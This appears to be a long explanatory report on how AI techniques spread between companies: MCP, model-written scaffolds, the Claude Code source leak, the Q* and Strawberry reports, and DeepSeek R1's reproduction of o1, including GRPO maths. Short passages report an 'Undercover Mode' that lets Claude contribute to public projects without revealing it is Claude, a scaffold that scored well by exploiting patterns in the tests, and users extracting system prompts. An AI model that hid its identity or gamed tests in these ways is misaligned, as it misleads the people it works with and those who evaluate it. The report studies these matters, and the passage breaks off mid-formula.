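Anthropic's rivals, including OpenAI and Google, adopted MCP in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI let Deep Research users connect the agent to MCP servers. A protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so Anthropic gained from its rivals' decisions, whereas OpenAI had little to gain from helping others rebuild Deep Research. Rivals only had to decide whether to support MCP, without working out a secret or matching a benchmark score. Adopting it gives a company's agents access to more tools, but the model still has to be good at choosing and using them.

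### When a model writes the scaffold

Published code isn't always easy to use. Several commenters on Hugging Face's post couldn't get the copy of Deep Research to run and asked for instructions. Another suggested giving the documentation to Cursor, an AI code editor, which they said could set the agent up "nicely" and even extend it.

Researchers at Salesforce and the University of Illinois studied a more ambitious version of this in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, published in August 2026. They asked strong models, the builders, to write scaffolds for a weaker one, the target. Each builder got written instructions, a demonstration of how to call the target, and 195 sample questions with answers. It could test its scaffold on the samples, study the failures and revise it. A person then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions the builder hadn't seen.

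The questions came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A simple question might be "Where will Anna look for her keys if Ben moved them while she was out?"

GPT-5.4-mini was the target in 57 of the 72 runs. It averaged 48.8% over the four tests without a scaffold and 76.3% with one, and every scaffold improved its score. Scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself averaged 68.1%, while those GPT-5.5 wrote for it averaged 87.5%. The best scaffold, by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%, and the 0.91 in the paper's abstract comes from this single run. A scaffold designed by people scored higher than all of these, at 93.9%.

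The other 15 runs used a stronger target, Gemini-3.5-flash, which improved from 76.1% to 87.1% on average. But in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, the scaffold lowered the model's score.

The researchers read the code of each scaffold and recorded which of twelve techniques it used. These are the figures for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Technique | What it does | Share of scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
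| Format enforcement | Makes sure a program can read the answer | 100% |
| Greedy decoding | Reduces randomness in the choice of tokens | 98% |
| Routing | Handles each of the four tests differently | 95% |
| Forced chain of thought | Has the model reason before it answers | 79% |
| Polarity logic | Deals with negatives and "most" or "least" questions | 79% |
| Token-budget tuning | Adjusts how much text the model may write | 75% |
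| Hybrid fallback | Combines rules in code with calls to the model | 60% |
| Deterministic solver | Works out answers in ordinary code | 54% |
| Structured extraction | Pulls out facts such as who saw what | 51% |
| Few-shot examples | Puts solved examples in the prompt | 21% |
| Verification | Checks an answer in a further step | 12% |
| Self-consistency | Takes a vote over several attempts | 5% |

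Chain of thought was common but made little difference. Scaffolds that used it averaged 76.5%, compared with 75.8% for those without it. Accuracy was much more closely related to the share of questions that a scaffold answered with code or fixed rules rather than the target's reasoning (a correlation of 0.72 across the runs that recorded this). One scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question this way and scored 87.9%. Opus had found regularities in the tests and written a program that exploited them, while the target had become no better at theory of mind. This approach would be harder to use on tasks that don't follow a pattern.

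The instructions barred the builders from searching the internet, so they couldn't look up scaffold designs while they worked. They must have learned techniques such as chain of thought and few-shot prompting in training, or worked them out from the sample questions. If they learned them in training, then capable coding models can themselves spread techniques. Published methods end up in the text that later models learn from, and anyone who asks such a model for a scaffold can get those methods without having read a paper or even knowing their names. A developer who stopped publishing could keep new methods out of that text, but could not easily remove the old ones from models already in use.

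The experiment doesn't show how much the builders remembered and how much they worked out, but memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Opus 4.7's scaffolds averaged 71.1% at its lowest reasoning effort setting and 85.6% at its highest. The model had the same training in both cases, so the extra 14.5 points came from more work on the problem. If models can work out useful techniques, keeping a method unpublished will give its developer less protection.

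## What do leaked system prompts and source code give away?

Hugging Face had to guess at the instructions inside Deep Research, but the system prompts of many other products are public because users have extracted and posted them online or because the developer publishes them. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, which gave away much more than a prompt would.

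### What a system prompt contains

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete system prompt of Ark, a small research agent. The first version had 13 lines, which told the model to follow the ReAct pattern and listed its tools. Ark's developers kept refining the prompt as the agent grew, and the prompt now has 33 lines, more than the control loop. It gives the model its role, confines it to one folder, and tells it to follow any local instructions it finds there.

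Commercial prompts are much longer. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of contradictions within system prompts, measured three of them.

| Agent | Developer | Lines | Characters | Where the text came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 1,490 | 78,000 | The software package that users install |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | 298 | 22,000 | A text file in an open repository |
| Gemini CLI | Google | 245 | 27,000 | Open code that assembles the prompt |

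The Gemini figures include every optional section, so an ordinary session may use a shorter prompt.

A few lines of such a prompt might read like this (the example is invented):

> Use edit_file to change an existing file. Always read the file first. If a job has more than three steps, write a to-do list and update it after each step. Keep replies under four lines unless the user asks for detail.

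A competitor learns from this that the agent has a dedicated editing tool, that it plans with a written list, and that its developer wants short answers. The competitor can also guess at past failures from the rules. "Always read the file first" is probably there because a model once edited files from memory and made mistakes.

Leaked prompt text doesn't show which rules work. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, found that more specific system prompts did not consistently make generated code more correct, and sometimes made it worse. A prompt inside Codeium's Windsurf editor, which Willison discusses in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, described the model as an expert coder who desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. A competitor could learn that somebody at Codeium had tried emotional pressure, but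 not whether it helped, or even whether the product sent that text to the model.

### Public collections and open repositories

The programmer Lucas Valbuena maintains a GitHub collection of prompts from more than 25 AI products, including Cursor, Devin and Claude Code. It had 142,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) when Augment Code, whose own coding tool is in the collection, wrote about it. Many folders also contain tool definitions, and contributors post new versions when the products change.

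Other collections focus on chatbots. *System Prompts Leaks* covers Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and SourcePulse's *leaked-system-prompts* page describes a collection that is about three years old. Readers usually can't check whether a posted prompt is complete or still in use.

Some developers publish their source code, so competitors don't need a leak. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents and found that OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral had developed theirs in the open. Competitors can legally copy the whole scaffold of an open agent, as Alibaba did when it based Qwen Code on Google's Gemini CLI. In May 2026 Google announced a successor to Gemini CLI, Antigravity CLI, whose source it doesn't publish.

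eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* interprets these choices as bets. A company that opens its scaffold expects its advantage to come from its model, its distribution or the speed of its product work, while a company that keeps the scaffold closed presumably thinks the scaffold is part of the advantage. Anthropic kept Claude Code closed.

### How Claude Code's source got out

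Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry where programmers download software. Before release, companies usually compress closed code into a form that computers can run but people can barely read. A source map is a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included one by mistake, and according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the map pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage. The Hacker News (2026) reported nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines.

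*Inside Claude Code*, from DeepLearning.AI, dates the release to 30 March 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained*, Chaofan Shou had posted a download link on X by 4:23 the next morning, US Eastern time. Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, so the official copy was probably public for no more than a day or two. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that people had archived the complete code in several GitHub repositories within hours, and DeepLearning.AI counts more than 40,000 forks, or copies, by the time Anthropic removed it.

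Anthropic confirmed the leak on 31 March. It blamed "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026) notes in the Fortune report *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the weights of the Claude models did not leak either.

She adds that the same thing happened in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and Anthropic took it down. Claude Code reached the general public only in May 2025, so outsiders could read the early design about three months before most customers could use the product.

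### What readers found in the code

Analysts were particularly interested in how Claude Code remembers things during long sessions. Hindustan Times describes a short index file that always stays in the model's context and contains only pointers to other files, which hold the information and which the agent opens when it needs them. The agent searches old conversations by keyword instead of reloading them. It updates its memory only after an action has succeeded, and it treats what it remembers as a hint to verify.

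Barbaste and colleagues used the leaked code for a more systematic study. They counted 43 tools, some of which the agent loads only when needed. When the model makes several tool calls at once, Claude Code runs them in parallel if they only read files, but runs edits one at a time. It treats every tool as unsafe to run in parallel unless a programmer has marked it as safe. A user would have trouble working out this rule from the agent's behavior alone.

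Their comparison also suggests what a competitor can leave out. None of the eleven agents was built on a general-purpose framework such as LangChain, and none searched code with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software compare the meanings of texts. They relied on simpler methods such as ordinary text search.

The code also contained features that Anthropic hadn't released. Axios reports dozens of switches for functions that looked finished, including one that lets Claude review its last session for lessons and a "persistent assistant" that keeps working while the user is idle. Hindustan Times says the background agent is called KAIROS, and describes an "Undercover Mode" that lets Claude contribute to public software projects without revealing that it is Claude.

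### Rewrites and takedowns

Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law on online copyright claims. The notice listed one repository and nearly 100 of its forks, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Some contained no leaked code, such as a fork by a developer called Theo that held only his own edit to a skill, a file of instructions for the agent (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the extra takedowns were unintentional, and Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the takedown to the 96 forks it had named.

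By then, Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer, had published a version that the notice didn't cover. Jin rebuilt the core architecture in Python within hours and released it as claw-code, as Shrivastava recounts in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*. Jin used oh-my-codex, which runs on top of OpenAI's Codex, so OpenAI's coding agent did much of the work of copying Anthropic's. *Claw Code*, a later copy of the project, is 96% Rust, a different programming language.

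The project's popularity is hard to determine. Claw Times found claims of 50,000, 72,000 and 100,000 stars in its own materials within a week.

Jin's project page, *claw-code*, calls the result a "clean-room" rewrite. In a conventional clean-room project, the people who write the new code have never seen the original, but the page describes a session that began with reading Claude Code's structure. Shrivastava leaves the legal question open. The page also calls the first version a basic foundation, with a much more capable one to follow, so "within hours" is how long it took to copy the outline of the architecture, and isn't evidence that anyone had matched Claude Code's performance.

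The takedowns did not get the original back. Barbaste and colleagues were still working from a circulating copy in July.

### What the leak was worth to a competitor

Axios called the leak a "free engineering education" for competitors, but also noted that outsiders had reverse-engineered Claude Code before. The system prompt was probably not secret either, since *Arbiter*'s copy came from the ordinary npm package. A competitor that only wanted a working coding agent already had several open ones available.

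Nobody appears to have published a test that gives the leaked prompt or code to another company's model and measures the gain. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who ran other models in the ordinary Claude Code program, which they could do without the leak. *Build-and-Find* (2026) did this with Xiaomi's MiMo models, for example, because those models had no suitable scaffold of their own.

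The results of such tests are mixed. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen models in Claude Code and two open scaffolds, OpenHands and OpenCode, on 65 tasks. On average across the models, Claude Code scored 3.3 points below OpenHands and level with OpenCode, and none of the differences between scaffolds was statistically significant. Switching from DeepSeek to GLM raised the score by 12.7 points. Claude Code did better in *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026), where a GLM model solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Code and 75.4% with Pi, a deliberately minimal open scaffold. Both runs used extra written skills, so the scaffolds alone may not explain the 5-point gap.

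Scaffolds can differ much more in cost than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three scaffolds with two models and found that success rates were within 8 points of each other, but the tokens used per solved task differed 40-fold. A competitor might therefore learn more from leaked code about saving money than about solving harder problems.

A scaffold's benefits can carry over to other models. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues began with an agent whose only tool was a command line, and had GPT-5.4 revise the scaffold over ten rounds. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line jobs, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then gave the finished scaffold, unchanged, to models from Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek, and each improved by between 5.1 and 10.1 points. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a scaffold tuned on GPT-5.3-Codex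 also helped all six other models tested.

Lin and colleagues also added the parts of their finished scaffold to the original agent one at a time. The tools, the long-term memory and the middleware (code that manages context and recovers from errors) each raised the score, but the new system prompt lowered it. This is only one scaffold, and a prompt written for a full set of parts may well do badly without them. Still, the result is a reason to expect a leaked prompt to help less than leaked source code, which includes all of the parts.

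None of these scaffolds had a model trained specifically for it, and such training can matter a great deal. *CoTrace* (2026) describes improving a scaffold and training a model together. One version of the model, fine-tuned on examples, solved 35.0% of SWE-bench Lite in its own scaffold but only 24.7% in a minimal scaffold from another group, where it often stopped without submitting a fix. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 34.7% in the minimal scaffold, so the training made it worse there. If Anthropic trains Claude to work with Claude Code's tools, a competitor with the source code has the scaffold but not the model trained for it.

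Competitors have imitated Claude Code, though not necessarily because of the leak. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions from April and July 2026 and found that OpenAI's Codex had adopted, word for word, Claude Code's names for hooks, the points at which a user's own commands run. Codex had also gained a tool for importing Claude Code sessions and settings. But Anthropic has to tell users the hook names so they can write their own hooks, and copying those names makes it easier for customers to switch. OpenAI would therefore have known the names and had a reason to copy them without the leak.

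The unreleased features are more likely to be something that competitors could learn about only from the source. Their designs became public before the features were released, so their disclosure lag would be negative by the definition used for other techniques. A competitor could also learn from them that Anthropic was working on agents that keep running without a user present, and start on its own version without copying any code.

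## What did the Q* and Strawberry reports tell outsiders, and how much did it help them?

The Q* reports gave outsiders much less to study than the Claude Code leak, which exposed half a million lines of source code. In November 2023, outsiders had only the name of OpenAI's secret reasoning project, Q*, and a few remarks from anonymous sources. OpenAI later renamed the project Strawberry and released the result as o1 in September 2024.

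### What the sources said

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) came out on 22 November, just after OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive its board had fired. Two people told Reuters that staff researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of them said that Q*, given "vast computing resources", could solve certain maths problems. It was only as good at maths as a grade-school pupil, but the results had made OpenAI's researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify what Q* could do and had not seen the letter.

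The Information, a technology news site, reported the same day that the model could solve maths problems it hadn't seen before, according to Understanding AI's explainer from that December, _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project_.

Much of the coverage was about the letter. A source for The Verge contradicted Reuters, but *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* points out that this was one source against two, and that they disagreed only about whether the board had received a letter and whether it mattered. The technical details got less attention. Hetzner's (2023) summary for Fortune, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, left out the detail about computing resources, one of the few hints about how Q* worked. Another hint was that OpenAI had merged two teams, Code Gen and Math Gen, to look for ways to make existing models reason better.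 That suggested an enhancement technique rather than a new kind of base model, although Reuters didn't say that this team had built Q*.

Eight months later OpenAI had not yet released a reasoning product, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) described human reasoning as still "somewhere on the horizon". Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), published on 13 July, gave outsiders more information. It drew on an internal document that its reporters had seen in May. The document described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do but not how it worked, which one source called a tightly kept secret even inside the company. Two other sources had watched demos in which Q* answered science and maths questions that were too hard for the models then on sale.

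In August The Information reported that OpenAI was hurrying to launch Strawberry, had shown it to US national security officials and was using it to develop its next large model, Orion. It also reported that, in the lead-up to Q*, OpenAI researchers had worked on test-time computation, which lets a model do more computing on a question before it answers. On 12 September Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that o1 was the model known internally as Strawberry.

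Most of what the sources said about Strawberry turned out to be right.

| Claim | Reported by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs a lot of computing to solve problems | Reuters, November 2023 | o1 spends more time computing before it answers |
| It depends on a special form of post-training (training after the base model is finished) | Reuters, July 2024 | OpenAI credited reinforcement learning |
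| It resembles STaR | Reuters, July 2024 | OpenAI hasn't confirmed this |
| It should browse the web by itself for "deep research" | Reuters, July 2024 | OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025 |
| It could launch in a chatbot as soon as the fall | The Information, August 2024 | ChatGPT subscribers got o1 in September |

A rival who read these reports would have learned more about OpenAI's product plans than about its training method. Reuters published the name "deep research" nearly seven months before OpenAI launched the product.

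### What the name suggested

Two days after the first reports, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert published _The Q* hypothesis_ (2023), one of the most detailed early attempts to work out the method. He remarked that nobody had ever speculated so much from the name of a method alone. His first guess, which he called a "tin hat theory", was that Q* merged Q-learning with A* search.

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning. It estimates a number *Q(s, a)* for each action *a* in each situation *s*, namely the total reward to expect from taking that action and making the best possible choices afterwards. In the simple case where an action always has the same result, the correct values satisfy

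$$Q^*(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning starts with poor estimates and repeatedly nudges the left side towards the right. For a maths problem, the situation would be the question plus the working so far, the action would be the next step, and the reward would come with a correct final answer.

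A* is a classic method for finding the shortest route through a network. It gives each partial route *n* a score

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where *g* is the distance covered and *h* is an estimate of the distance left. Suppose one route has covered 30 km with about 50 km to go, and another has covered 45 km with about 20 km to go. Their scores are 80 and 65, so A* extends the second route. In a combined method, the learned *Q* values could replace the estimate *h*, and the program would use them to decide which half-finished solution to continue.

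Lambert then had to work out what the program would search through. He first suggested turns in a conversation, then decided that individual reasoning steps were more likely. He may have misread the name. Q* is also the standard textbook symbol for the best possible *Q* values, as in the equation above, and has nothing to do with A* when used that way. Lambert considered this meaning but thought it unlikely.

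### Scoring steps and searching through them

Lambert's fuller hypothesis combined tree-of-thoughts prompting to produce many lines of reasoning, a process reward model to score them, and reinforcement learning on the results.

Researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind had introduced Tree of Thoughts in May 2023. With this method, a language model generates several next steps, rates how promising they are, and continues from the best ones. They tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 1, 4, 6 and 8, a model might begin with 8 + 6 = 14, but it can't get from there to 24 with the remaining 1 and 4. A tree search can drop that branch and try 8 − 4 = 4, then 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 × 1 = 24. An ordinary chain of thought follows only one branch, so a bad first step can lead to a wrong answer.

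The process reward model came from OpenAI's own "Let's Verify Step by Step", also from May 2023, the paper behind the 800,000 human step labels. Take the bus problem again, where 25 people are on board, 9 get off and 4 get on. A process reward model might give the step "25 − 9 = 16" a 0.98 probability of being correct, and the step "16 − 4 = 12" only 0.05. One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the probabilities of its steps:

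$$\text{score}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

This solution gets about 0.05. One that continues with "16 + 4 = 20", a step scored at 0.97, gets about 0.95. A check on the final answer would also reject the first solution, but wouldn't show which step was wrong. OpenAI's *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the paper, reports that the step-scoring system clearly beat scoring by final answers alone and solved 78% of a representative sample of problems from MATH, which is harder than GSM8K.

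Published work mostly used these scores to choose among finished answers, but Lambert expected a bigger gain from training on the scores. He guessed that OpenAI was using offline reinforcement learning, which trains a model on stored, scored solutions instead of having it write new ones during training. In his account, the "vast computing resources" went into having an AI score every step, because paying people to do it would have been too expensive.

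Other commentators drew on the same research. The explainer in Understanding AI, whose author said he had no inside sources, covered OpenAI's verifiers, step-by-step checking and Tree of Thoughts, and then AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. When the Strawberry story broke, Romero (2024), in *OpenAI Project Leaked*, repeated his earlier view that Q* combined language models with search, self-play and reinforcement learning. He wrote that "we finally know what Q* is", although Reuters' document didn't describe the method.

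AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which became a popular guess for o1 as well. The program explores a tree of moves by making many trips down it from the current position. On each trip it has to balance moves that have worked well against moves it has hardly tried. A common rule is to pick the move *i* with the largest value of

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the total reward from earlier trips through that move, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of those trips, *N* is the number of trips through the position above it, and *c* sets how adventurous the search is. When the program reaches a new position, it estimates how good that position is and updates the totals for every move on the way there. In a language model, the positions would be partial solutions and the moves would be reasoning steps.

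### How the guesses held up

OpenAI has not published o1's training method, so outsiders cannot check every guess. When it released the model, it said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. In a talk, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, three of the model's developers also credited reinforcement learning for o1's ability to break problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors (El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo, 2024). Lambert and Romero were right about reinforcement learning, and the commentators were right to look at step-by-step reasoning.

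The list of people who worked on o1 somewhat supports the step-scoring guess. OpenAI names 21 "foundational contributors", and four of them (Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever) co-wrote "Let's Verify Step by Step", which has ten authors. Jason Wei, who had led Google's chain-of-thought paper, is on the list too. But researchers change methods, and the credits don't show what these people did on o1.

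Better evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled o1, and a report on its training. The report listed process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search as unsuccessful attempts.

DeepSeek's paper gave three reasons for dropping process reward models. First, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Second, checking whether each step is correct is hard, because automatic labels weren't good enough and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. Third, when a learned model gives the rewards, the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning better, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, which is roughly how OpenAI had used one in 2023, but the benefit didn't justify the extra computing during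 large-scale training.

Tree search was difficult because there were so many branches. A Go board has at most 361 points to play, whereas a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and a solution can be thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand at each point, but then the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a second model to judge partial solutions, and DeepSeek had trouble training a good one. As with process reward models, the method could help while the model was answering, but DeepSeek couldn't use it to make the model steadily better.

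DeepSeek cautioned that its failures didn't prove these methods couldn't work, but its results do show that a developer could match o1 without them. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), from Lambert's newsletter, goes further, concluding that o1 "really was, and is, a language model" whose new behaviour came from a lot of reinforcement learning. Lambert's guess about stored solutions didn't match R1's training either, because the model kept writing new attempts and a program checked their answers.

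A reasoning model does search in a loose sense. It writes a step, follows it with something like "that was wrong", and tries another approach, all in one long chain of thought without a separate program to manage the branches. Understanding AI noted in 2023 that GPT-4 could backtrack by writing more text. It said this "wouldn't scale well" and that the model would do better with something like a backspace key, but reinforcement learning later made backtracking in text work.

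The STaR comparison, which came from a source and not a commentator, was closer to what worked than the search theories were. STaR is close to a simple form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights *θ* in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

where *x* is the problem, *z* is a chain of thought that the model has written, and *R* is the reward. If *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the wrong chains drop out of the sum, and what remains is training on the correct ones. That is STaR without its hints, apart from differences in how often the model writes new attempts. A reader in July 2024 who took the comparison seriously could have started from a published paper and a simple program for checking answers. But Reuters' source said only that the methods were similar, and the report gave no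 sign of how much training it would take or whether OpenAI also used search.

### Did the rumours help anyone?

Some open researchers did follow the search idea. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) documents one team's work in the less than four weeks between o1's release and 8 October 2024. The team made four attempts to construct long chains of thought, and the main one included work on a process reward model and a tree of reasoning steps. Other academics thought o1 probably combined tree search, step-by-step supervision and reinforcement learning, and possibly document retrieval. DeepSeek spent time on the same ideas before giving them up. OpenAI's publications and AlphaGo's success also suggested search, so the press reports weren't the only reason researchers pursued it.

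The argument that the rumours helped is that a developer is more willing to fund an uncertain line of research after hearing that a competitor has had a large gain from it. Interconnects argues that a new technical recipe rarely protects a company for long, because leaks or the motivation from a proof of concept "normally get the knowledge out". It adds that rumours about o1 had mentioned reinforcement learning without a prior fine-tuning stage, which is how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1. In this case the rumours included part of a working recipe, but outsiders didn't understand how to make it work.

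The Q* reports were weak as a proof of concept. They described grade-school maths, which Google's PaLM had already done fairly well with chain-of-thought prompting, and nobody outside could test the model. Well-connected researchers also had other reasons to work on reasoning. Lambert had been hearing about process reward models off the record for six months before the name Q* came out. *Are Open Models Catching Up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two public clues, OpenAI's paper on step scoring and its hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker-playing AI. It also says that every major lab was publishing research on test-time computation by mid-2024. The press reports didn't start this work, though they may have made it seem more urgent.

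In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that OpenAI kept o1's capabilities secret for ten months, counting from the first Q* reports in November 2023 to o1's release. The true period could be longer, because Q* may have existed well before those reports, or shorter, because the version the press described then may have been much weaker than o1. About the training method, they say only that OpenAI was "initially pretty secretive" about reinforcement learning with chains of thought, and they repeat a rumour that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about it.

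The method remained secret after o1 was released. Outsiders got a full outline of a working method in January 2025 from DeepSeek's report on R1, fourteen months after the first Q* stories. No open model comparable to o1 appeared during the ten months of rumours, but R1 appeared about four months after people could use and measure o1.

This makes a working product look far more useful to competitors than press reports about a secret one, but open base models had improved in the meantime. DeepSeek trained R1 from its V3 model, and Interconnects stresses that this kind of training needs a very strong base model. V3, which came out only in December 2024, was the first open model to roughly match GPT-4o in the comparison by Cloutier and colleagues. An open developer who had learned OpenAI's whole method in November 2023 would have had no base model nearly as good to try it on.

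## How was OpenAI's o1 reproduced in the open within about four months?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. Outsiders could now test a working reasoning model and read a short official account of it. DeepSeek published R1 and its training report on 20 January 2025, 130 days later.

### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

In the announcement, El-Kishky and colleagues credited reinforcement learning and published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question maths exam for the strongest American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning in one graph, and with the time the model spent thinking about each problem in the other. The graphs may have been the most useful part of the announcement for a competitor, because they suggested that more training of the same kind would keep helping.

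Scores also rose sharply. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems in a single attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the stronger o1, which OpenAI hadn't released yet, solved 74.4%. OpenAI reached 93% by having o1 write 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function. This method may have encouraged the theories about process reward models and search.

The announcement didn't name the algorithm or say what problems o1 had trained on, how OpenAI calculated the rewards, or how much compute the training took. The *o1 System Card*, which OpenAI (2024) updated in December, described the training in the same general terms.

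OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning traces and showed users a summary written by a model. API customers paid for the hidden tokens but couldn't read them, which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found frustrating. For safety reasons, OpenAI wanted the option of monitoring an unedited chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating a user, and it didn't want to show people text that it hadn't trained to follow its policies. It also cited "competitive advantage". It did publish o1-preview's chain of thought for a few sample problems.

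### Attempts before R1

*O1 Replication Journey*, a project led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, started with those eight samples. The researchers counted the tokens, lines and keywords in each, and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to go through o1's reasoning on maths problems. Harder problems had longer chains of thought, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" tended to appear where the model reconsidered its approach.

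The team concluded that a model should train on whole explorations, including the wrong turns. An ordinary training example for the bus problem would go straight from 25 − 9 = 16 to 16 + 4 = 20. An example in the team's style might read:

> After the first stop, 25 − 9 = 16 people are left. Then 16 − 4 = 12. Wait, those 4 people got on, so I should add them. 16 + 4 = 20.

To produce such examples, the researchers walked through their trees of reasoning steps and had GPT-4 polish some of them, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 327 examples. It scored about 8 percentage points higher on a 500-problem MATH test than the same model trained on direct solutions. The researchers weren't trying to match o1's performance, which they considered extremely challenging with so little information.

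Another project, Open-o1, published a dataset of long chains of thought. Small Llama and Qwen models trained on it wrote more like o1 and improved on reasoning tests. Both projects used supervised fine-tuning to imitate the visible form of o1's reasoning, and neither reproduced the large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had credited for that reasoning.

Stronger models soon followed. Before the end of 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, was a hosted preview, so people could try it but couldn't study its weights. Interconnects noted at the time that R1 came out on the same day as another reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. Neither team could therefore have built its model from the other's report.

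### Training R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 and its predecessor, R1-Zero. Both started from V3-Base, the base model of DeepSeek's V3. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek had already trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

R1-Zero was trained entirely with reinforcement learning. A short prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each, for a total of 512. A program scored every attempt, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers properly.

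The rewards were verifiable. On a maths problem, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 in maths, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is right.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

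DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If a group of *G* attempts earns rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>G</sub>*, the advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

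Suppose the model makes four attempts at the bus problem and answers 20, 12, 38 and 12. Only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 (ignoring the reward for the markers). Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the first attempt more likely and the others less likely.

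If three of the four attempts had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.6, and the wrong one would have had −1.7. The model therefore learns most from a rare success or failure. If all four attempts earn the same reward, it learns nothing from the comparison, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard.

The full objective also limits how far the model can move at once. For a question *q*, let *ρ<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the updated model *π<sub>θ</sub>* would write attempt *o<sub>i</sub>*, divided by the probability under the older version that actually wrote it:

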